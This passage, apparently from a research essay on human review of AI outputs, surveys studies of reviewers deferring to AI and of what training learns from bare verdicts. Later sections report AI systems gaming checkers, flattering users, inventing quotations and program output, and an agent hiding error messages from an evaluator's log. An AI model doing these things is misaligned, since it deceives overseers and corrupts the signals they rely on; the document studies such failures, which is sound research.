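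After the task, the researchers asked participants to justify their choices. Seventy-seven percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants could recall most of what they had decided, and over half considered the recommendation mainly their own work. They needn't have been dishonest, since someone convinced by a good argument may sincerely adopt it and see no need to say where it came from. Some overlap would also occur without any influence, because the number of good arguments for measuring yield per hectare is limited.

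The trial doesn't show that these experts would have accepted bad advice. Both options were defensible, so following the agent didn't mean missing an error, and an analyst with no strong preference lost little by following it. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but assignment was still random. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the result as a question about human oversight, and the most direct lesson is about what a written reason can prove.

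Suppose an AI assistant tells a reviewer that an emissions figure probably comes from the wrong year, and the reviewer rejects the figure and types "wrong year". The reviewer may never have opened the company's report, even though the entry looks like a checked rejection with a diagnosis. If the assistant was wrong, a developer who counts its opinion and the reviewer's as two independent findings will be more confident in the same mistake. It would help to record which page of the report the reviewer opened, and whether they opened it before or after reading the assistant's argument.

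## What checking costs, and what happens when reviewers must do more than reject

Many of the people who accepted wrong outputs had the evidence a click away. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. They offered this as an alternative to a common explanation, automation bias.

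### Checking as a choice

On this account, a person who gets an answer from an AI can do the task alone, verify the answer or rely on it unchecked. Relying on it takes almost no effort, so people do that unless checking is easy enough or the stakes are high enough. They may weigh these factors unconsciously.

The account makes sense of several experiments in which explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong answers. In one, people estimated a meal's calories from a photo, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list took about as much work as estimating the calories without it.

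Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so a person could catch the mistake by following the path instead of solving the maze.

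When the path wasn't shown, people accepted more wrong exits as the mazes grew. Highlighting the path made no difference on 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 grids, but it reduced acceptance of wrong exits on 50 by 50 grids, which took a lot of effort to solve alone. A written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to trace, helped less than the highlighted line. Higher pay for right answers also made people accept fewer wrong exits.

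An AI's answer to a maze is unusually easy to check. The line always showed the AI's route faithfully, and anyone who finds it crossing a wall knows the answer is wrong. A wrong emissions figure seldom has such an obvious sign of error.

### When a check is worth its cost

We can turn the account into a break-even rule. Suppose a reviewer accepts an output unless a check turns up a problem. As before, p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss if someone uses a wrong output, and V is the value lost if the reviewer rejects a right one. The check costs K, catches a share h of wrong outputs and leads the reviewer to reject a share f of right ones. Checking is worthwhile when

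p × h × L − (1 − p) × f × V > K

The first term is the average loss that the check prevents, and the second is the average loss it causes through unfounded rejections.

Suppose checking an emissions figure takes two minutes, catches 80% of wrong figures and rejects 5% of correct ones. A wrong figure that gets through takes an hour to fix, and rejecting a correct one wastes half an hour.

| Share of figures that are wrong | Loss prevented per check | Loss from unfounded rejections per check | Worth two minutes? | Loss per error at which the check breaks even |
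|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Yes | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | No | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 1% | 0.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | No | 7 hours 16 minutes |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, and only the model improves. At an error rate of 1%, the check would do harm even if it took no time, because the unfounded rejections do more damage than the errors it catches would have done. A reviewer can reasonably stop checking at that point.

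In the table, every error wastes an hour, but the errors that remain may waste more. A company will probably give a better model more important work, and colleagues who use its outputs may stop double-checking them. If the error rate falls from 20% to 1% while the loss per error rises from one hour to ten, the two-minute check is worthwhile again. But a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred figures has little chance to notice that each error now wastes more time. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower h and make checking less useful just as each missed error became more serious.

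The rule also requires an estimate of p, which a reviewer who never checks can't update. So checking a small random sample can be worthwhile even when checking everything isn't.

### When someone else pays for the error

The break-even rule assumes that the person who does the checking also bears the losses. In most workplaces, the reviewer spends the two minutes and someone else bears the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a rational worker in this position who knows how accurate the AI is and has no bias towards machines. She chooses how much work to hand over and how hard to check the output. Checking harder catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself.

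If she hands over a task, it succeeds with probability

a + (1 − a) × q × w

where a is the AI's accuracy, w is her own, and q is the share of the AI's errors that she catches. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she is right 75% of the time and she catches half its errors, the result is 78%, which is better than either alone. If she catches none, it is 65%.

The main result is that such a worker does one of three things, depending on her abilities. She does everything by hand, hands everything over and checks it, or hands everything over unchecked. Once she delegates, she checks only if the first bit of effort pays for itself:

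AI's error rate × value of redoing a failed task × errors caught per unit of effort > cost per unit of effort

The value of redoing a task is the reviewer's chance of getting it right times what success is worth to her, minus the effort the work takes. The AI's error rate multiplies this value, so the gain from checking shrinks as the AI improves.

As an AI becomes more accurate, people who are poor at catching errors stop checking first. With the values Huang and colleagues use for their illustrations, a worker for whom the burden of doing a task by hand is 2.5 units checks an AI that is right 65% of the time if her best effort would catch more than 26% of its errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she checks only if she could catch more than 71%.

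A worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the amount of work she hands over, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating them all. A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a sudden switch, where a worker who did everything by hand delegates everything and checks nothing. The switch becomes gradual if delegation gets more burdensome as she does more of it.

That can make the work worse. Imagine a worker who is right 75% of the time, can't spot the AI's errors, and spends 1.5 units of effort on each task. She values a success 14 units more than a failure. If the AI is right 60% of the time, delegating would save her 1.5 units but lose her 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 through extra failures, so she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 through extra failures, so she delegates every task. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the share of tasks done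 correctly from 75% to 70%. She gains 0.8 units per task, but her employer, who values a success 26 units more than a failure and bears 30% of the burden of her effort, loses 0.85.

In the model, paying workers for visible checking makes more of them check, while overestimating the AI's accuracy makes more of them delegate without checking. Checkers in the model can miss errors but never reject correct outputs, so the model can't represent a case like the 1% row in the table, where checking does harm.

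Huang and colleagues have not tested the model on real workers either. They show how to fit it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest x-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. From these results they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working without it. But the 9% comes from a single case, the difference between 14 and 15.

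### Making reviewers enter the right answer

Some review forms make rejecting an output more work than accepting it. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 crowdworkers. Half of them had to enter the correct value when they marked a figure incorrect, while the other half only had to click. Accepting a figure took one click for everybody.

The expected-loss rule for rejecting an output predicts the effect. If a rejection requires extra work that costs r, rejecting is the better choice only when

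p > (V + r) / (V + L)

If V is one minute and L is nine minutes, a reviewer who can reject without extra work should reject any output that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If rejecting also requires a minute of typing, the threshold rises to 20%. The reviewer sees the same evidence and is just as suspicious, but now accepts some outputs they would have rejected before.

The crowdworkers behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones. In the raw comparison, they were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), or about one more right decision for every seven people, with seven scored screens each. In a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent, the requirement made no difference to accuracy but still reduced both total and unfounded rejections. The requirement probably raised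 the rejection threshold and left discernment about the same.

The small gain in the raw comparison may not carry over to other tasks. An unusually high 79% of reviewers rejected a correct figure for the technology company BlackBerry, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity. Discouraging rejections raises accuracy on a figure like that. It would usually do the same in a system where 95% of outputs are right, even though more errors would get through.

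The type of error mattered far more than the requirement. Reviewers caught 82% of slips in digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of breaches of the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain that 31%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference to accuracy, whereas higher pay did help in the mazes. Trying harder can help a person follow a line until it hits a wall, but doesn't teach them how companies count emissions. But the bonus was only 75 pence, so it may have been too small to matter.

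Reviewers also barely adjusted their suspicion as they went along. Those who began with three wrong figures were hardly more likely to reject later figures than those who began with three correct ones. Reviewers spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Their prior attitudes toward AI seemed to matter more. People who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This finding is weaker than the others because fewer than half the reviewers had answered the attitude survey, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random.

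Reviewers in the experiment had to give the right answer but not the cause of the error, so the result is only indirect evidence about requiring reasons. Choosing "wrong year" from a menu might be even less work than typing a number, while tracing the cause inside the system would be far more work. Still, if typing a few digits made people reject less, writing a paragraph would probably have a larger effect. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document every rejection of an AI's credit recommendation, but they didn't test this. Their task also lasted only ten screens, and typing might feel more burdensome on the hundredth.

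They suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting takes only a click again. It also follows from the formula that if accepting an output takes as much extra work as rejecting it, the extra work cancels out and the threshold returns to where it was. For example, whether they accept or reject an output, reviewers could mark the row in the table that settles the question. That takes longer, but an organisation could ask for it on a random sample of outputs, chosen before anyone has judged them.

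### Source passages and AI explanations

Designers can also make checking easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge an AI's answers to questions such as where a study took place. The questions were about three articles on threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm rated most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

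The researchers report time, accuracy and how often people accepted the answers. The last four rows of the table are calculated from these averages and are approximate.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
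| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and their discernment was nearly equal. But people who read an AI explanation became much less willing to reject any answer, right or wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because most of the answers were right.

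Over 100 answers, reviewers using the AI explanations instead of the paragraphs would save about 13 minutes and make about 10 fewer unfounded rejections, but they would miss 12 more errors. If each unfounded rejection wastes one minute, the explanations are the better choice only if each missed error wastes less than about two minutes, the break-even point.

The comparison was somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The model sometimes objected anyway. A model that gives arguments for and against an answer might do less damage.

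When an answer was a list or a summary, people who saw only three paragraphs rejected more answers than people who had the whole article. The researchers suggest that they may have rejected answers they couldn't confirm. This is reasonable for a cautious reviewer, but if the log doesn't record reasons, nobody reading it can tell whether the reviewer found an answer false or just couldn't confirm it.

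Evidence helps only if people open it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and asked them to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same page. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked links to outside websites only 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks were different, but the gap suggests that even the small effort of leaving the page discourages people from checking.

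Explanations reduced this checking. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% when the AI explained its verdict or its uncertainty. Yet the groups used wrong verdicts about equally often, 36% of the time on average. The explanations quoted from the documents, so participants could compare the two. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants who read AI explanations had no article to compare them with, which may be why explanations did more harm there.

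Some participants trusted evidence more if it contained statistics, even though Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so nobody could tell where the numbers came from. Participants opened documents at a high rate partly because the task gave them nothing else to do. In an early trial, people who had to judge whether a claim was true read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it.

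### Explanations on easy and hard decisions

In the mazes, explanations helped only when the task was hard. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. In that study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also explained its choice by highlighting the words that had most influenced it. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder. On the hardest biographies, the highlights may have made people accept more wrong suggestions.

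The two results are consistent because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze takes longer to solve, but it has one right exit and anyone can see whether a path hits a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one profession fits it. Zhang and colleagues measured this difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI. Highlighting the word "patients" would show why the AI chose "physician", but it wouldn't help anyone rule out "surgeon". An explanation makes checking easier only if it points to something that would look different if the answer were wrong.

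Many medical images are more like the biographies than the mazes. In the essay *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches medical AI, describes a 2023 study in which 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which areas of the chest x-ray the AI had used recovered little of that loss. Knowing that the AI used a particular area gives little help to a clinician who can't tell from that area whether the patient has pneumonia.

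### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for overseers of agents. This takes extra time on every case.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students). Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But they set it to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer before they heard the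 recording.

Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. As the AI got worse, participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial judgements of the people who judged first had not become less accurate over the experiment, so they were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

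Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves more than the AI. Given what they had been told, that was not foolish. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 86%

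So the doctor should give way in almost every disagreement. Frequent disagreement, however, is a warning sign. The doctor would disagree with a working AI on about two recordings in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong on eight. Few people keep count while listening to heart sounds, but software could do so easily if doctors recorded their judgements first. This extra step might help a hospital monitor the AI even if it doesn't protect the doctor from a wrong answer.

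When participants who judged first disagreed with the AI, they could only replay the same recording, much as the bone-age specialists at Urbanside could only look at the same x-ray again. The result might be different for a doctor who can examine the patient or order a test. The experiment was also more extreme than most real failures. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so they can't say whether the mismatch or the AI's wrong answers produced the gap between the groups.

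Other studies disagree about whether it helps to make a judgment before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance.

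That trial also showed one way that judging first can spoil the AI's answer. When the AI had seen the physician's list of three possible diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges that the researchers examined. When the AI answered first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. A physician who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back and feel more confident for no good reason. Bihorac would have the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's. This keeps the two opinions separate but requires a full reading of every case, so it makes most sense where a disagreement could change what happens to the patient.

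## What a model can learn from a bare rejection

A verdict without a reason gives a model very little information to learn from, and information theory sets an upper limit on how much.

### Less than one bit per verdict

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. If reviewers reject a share p of all outputs, each verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

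bits. This is highest, at one bit, when reviewers reject half the outputs. It falls to zero when they reject everything or nothing, because then anyone could predict the verdict.

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, so a verdict carries on average at most 0.19 bits for a command and at most 0.96 bits for a plan. For commands, most of that information comes from rejections. A rejection carries about 5 bits, while an approval carries only 0.04 because it is almost always expected, but 1,000 prompts produce only 30 rejections.

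A real reviewer's verdict carries less information about whether an output was wrong than the verdict of a reviewer who never erred. Reviewers A and B each judged 100 emissions figures, 20 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer's verdict would carry 0.72 bits about whether a figure was wrong. To get the amount for a real reviewer, we take the uncertainty in their verdict and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if we knew whether the figure was wrong. That gives 0.36 bits for A and 0.003 for B, who rejected almost everything. A developer would need roughly 140 of B's verdicts to learn as much as from one of A's.

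A reason can give a model more information than the verdict. Suppose a wrong figure always has one of three equally likely faults: it comes from the wrong year, it has a slipped digit, or it breaks the reporting definitions. After a bare rejection, all three are still equally likely. Naming the actual fault adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

The reason has to be reliable, though. If a reviewer names the right fault 60% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 20% of the time, the reason adds only 0.2 bits. Bits also measure how much uncertainty a message removes, not how useful it is. A single "no" was enough for the robot in the off-switch game, but training has to change how a model behaves on tasks that nobody has judged yet, which takes far more than one rejection.

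### Finding the step that failed

Long outputs make learning harder. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, where a model gets a correction for every token (a word or part of a word), with reinforcement learning, where it usually gets a single number, often just success or failure, at the end of an output that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

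Suppose a coding agent takes 20 steps and only the fourteenth is wrong. Training on the rejection makes all 20 steps less likely, including the 19 good ones. Working out which step caused the failure is the *credit assignment* problem. Training on enough attempts solves it. The good steps also appear in outputs that reviewers accept, and training on those outputs offsets the penalty. The bad step appears mostly in rejected outputs, so it gradually becomes rarer.

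Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method, builds this comparison into training. The model answers the same question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same verdict, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. With four independent answers, each with a chance p of rejection, the probability of this is

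p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

or 16% when reviewers reject 39% of answers and 89% when they reject 3%.

The problem is just as bad when a model almost always fails. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that, in an idealised setting where a share ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the change the model needs takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. At a success rate of 1%, that is about 100 attempts.

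Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, estimates that such methods yield roughly one bit of information per attempt. It therefore advises that developers can often train a small add-on instead of adjusting the whole model.

### When reviewers err at random

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose first that every verdict has the same chance e of flipping, whatever the output. Reviewers then accept a right answer with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e. Training works with the difference between these:

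(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

When 10% of verdicts are wrong, 80% of the signal remains. At 40%, only 20% remains, and at 50% there is none. Below 50%, more data can make up for the loss because random errors average out. A developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts for the same precision, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow for reviewers who err more in one direction than the other. The signal then shrinks by the factor

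J = 1 − missed-error rate − unfounded-rejection rate

J equals the hit rate minus the unfounded-rejection rate, so it is 0.8 for Reviewer A and 0.05 for Reviewer B. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, training with any J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as training with perfect verdicts, only more slowly. When J is zero, the model being trained learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets steadily worse. When they corrupted the verdicts on Python programming tasks while training a small language model, its accuracy did switch from rising to falling as J dropped below zero.

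J can also differ between types of error. The crowdworkers caught 82% of slipped digits but only 31% of definition errors. If they had also rejected 31% of correct figures, J would have been 0.51 for digits and zero for definitions. A model trained on their verdicts would then get better at avoiding slipped digits but learn nothing about definitions, however many verdicts they gave.

Developers usually have limited training time, so slower learning often means a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the researchers had reversed the verdicts for 40% of the questions. With accurate verdicts, it reached 76%. But a model from a different family collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, random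 errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small set of outputs whose correctness is known, then adjusts the training signal. On a programming benchmark, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%. A log of bare rejections doesn't contain the error rates, so somebody has to verify a sample. Gupta and Joshi also describe a related correction that failed even with the true rates, because the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes instead of being random.

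### When reviewers follow a surface cue

Now suppose that reviewers respond to tone as well as to correctness.

| | Warm answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 30% |

A model that gives a blunt, wrong answer can raise its chance of acceptance from 30% to 60% by getting the answer right, or to 70% by staying wrong but sounding warm. Warmth is probably also easier to learn. A hundred times as many verdicts would make these percentages more precise, but would still reward warmth over correctness.

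The numbers are invented, but people do judge this way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of human preferences that Anthropic collected for training. Evaluators were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

Even inconsistent judgements can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's view of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random, removing those raters should have barely changed the averages.

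In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted patterned errors in an automatic checker to see what a model would learn from them. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one version, the checker accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving because every answer now passed.

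In another version, the word that guaranteed acceptance was "python". The model started writing Python code that it couldn't run and making up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended up getting 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. The two words differ in the behaviour that comes with them, since an answer can open with "Certainly" and still contain good arithmetic, but one with invented program output almost never does.

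Wrong rejections did much less damage than wrong acceptances. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common mathematical format, the model dropped the format and then learned normally. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the models eventually learned to do the sums. One switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. So for training, a reviewer who wrongly rejects answers with some surface feature usually does less harm than one who wrongly accepts them. The model can still pick up a strange habit, and if reviewers reject everything on some topic, it can't learn that topic.

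A checker with a low error rate at the start can still lead to poor results. A checker that accepted both slightly high and slightly low answers made more errors at first than one that accepted errors in only one direction, but it led to better results. The one-sided checker pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Egashira and colleagues partly repaired the damage by using an accurate checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Because they planted the errors themselves and used only arithmetic, their experiments show what patterned errors can do, but not how often human reviewers cause such failures. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the errors were not planted. A model was trained against another model that rated solutions too highly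 based on their opening words, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even unbiased evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour, because they don't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory of this. In its simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages before they reach the log.

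Suppose the evaluator would score a visible failure at −5, no attempt at 0 and a concealed failure at −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance of concealment gives the silent log an average score of

0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 0 = −1.8

which beats the −5 for an honest error message. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Hiding them therefore never lowers the agent's score, and raises it whenever the installation fails. The agent would stop gaining from concealment only if the evaluator, on seeing a silent log, were at least 83% sure that it had hidden something.

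Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long log to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator differs from the behaviour that is best, then compared with the best behaviour, it must either make the evaluator overrate the agent more (*deceptive inflation*) or give up real value so that the evaluator underrates the agent less (*overjustification*). The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that evaluators choose fairly rationally given what they believe, though real evaluators are probably less rational.

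Unlimited feedback doesn't always solve the problem. Even a developer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log can learn only the average value of the possibilities that look alike. In the CUDA example, the evaluator can't distinguish a normal successful installation from one with suppressed errors, so the developer can't learn from any number of verdicts how the evaluator would value each. In the second example, the verdicts do contain enough information. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which the training procedure accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three. The theory had predicted that one of those three would remain ambiguous, and they attributed the agent's success there to luck.

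Showing evaluators the full output of the command would help here. Asking them for reasons wouldn't, because they can't name an error they never saw. The participant who trusted the agent's log of a food order couldn't have named the error either, and a developer who trained on that acceptance would be rewarding a false log.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this danger, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote Python programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they imitated human checking by rewarding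 any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then asked people to judge the outputs of both versions on 250 questions from each dataset. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
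|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate. The question-answering model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

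Later work undermines the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the full text on ICLR Blogposts, they say they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

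The rise from 41% to 65% therefore can't be used to estimate what ordinary training does to a model. The study still shows that one model can fool people much more easily than another model of about the same accuracy, even when people have several minutes per output.

Other evidence supports the general point. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a model before and after this kind of training. The share of answers the evaluator rated perfect rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers looked for: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and statements that are true but misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because the model had become too flattering.

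### Where plain verdicts work well

Despite these problems, developers have trained very capable models on bare verdicts. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each output. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that it did as well as or better than direct preference optimization, which needs comparisons between answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

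KTO starts from r, the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an output than it was at the start. It compares r with z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for outputs labelled good, and σ(β(z − r)) for outputs labelled bad,

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep it is. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an example that the model finds very hard to fit has little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps KTO ignore mislabelled examples, though it may also ignore correct examples that are merely difficult.

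The researchers took existing comparisons and labelled each preferred answer "good" and the other "bad". On a test of school mathematics, a model trained on these labels got 53.5% right, compared with 40.0% for one trained on the original pairs. A model trained on only one answer from each pair still got 50.0%. In another experiment, the researchers threw away 90% of the good examples, and KTO still beat the older method. This matters for anyone with many recorded rejections and few approvals. *MR-Align* (2025) has since built on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

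KTO's success is good evidence that feedback doesn't have to come as comparisons. But neither KTO's labels nor comparisons such as "this answer is better" give a reason, so the experiments don't show whether adding reasons would help.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers is an even stronger case. It has become the main way to improve reasoning in mathematics and code, and the model usually learns only whether its final answer was right. In mathematics, the checkers tend to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones, which is the less harmful mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but that the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of right answers, often because of unusual formatting. Tests for code are more prone to the opposite mistake and pass some faulty programs.

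Automatic checkers also produce verdicts on a scale that people can't match. Each of the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues used 256 answers per step for up to 500 steps, which makes up to 128,000 verdicts. A reviewer who took 55 seconds per answer, as the crowdworkers did with emissions figures, would need almost 2,000 hours for that many, or about a year of full-time work. Human verdicts would also be much less accurate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, AI judges that were right no more than 81% of the time left a model worse than before training, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. The crowdworkers were right about two-thirds of the time, though on a different task.

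Even perfect verdicts can only select among answers the model already produces. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a chance of a right answer that starts at zero stays at zero, because there is never a success to reinforce. A person who explained the mistake could raise that chance above zero.

### Adding a written critique

Song and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and story writing. A much larger model critiqued its answers, and the small model used the critiques to try again. At test time it got no critiques and had to answer correctly on the first try.

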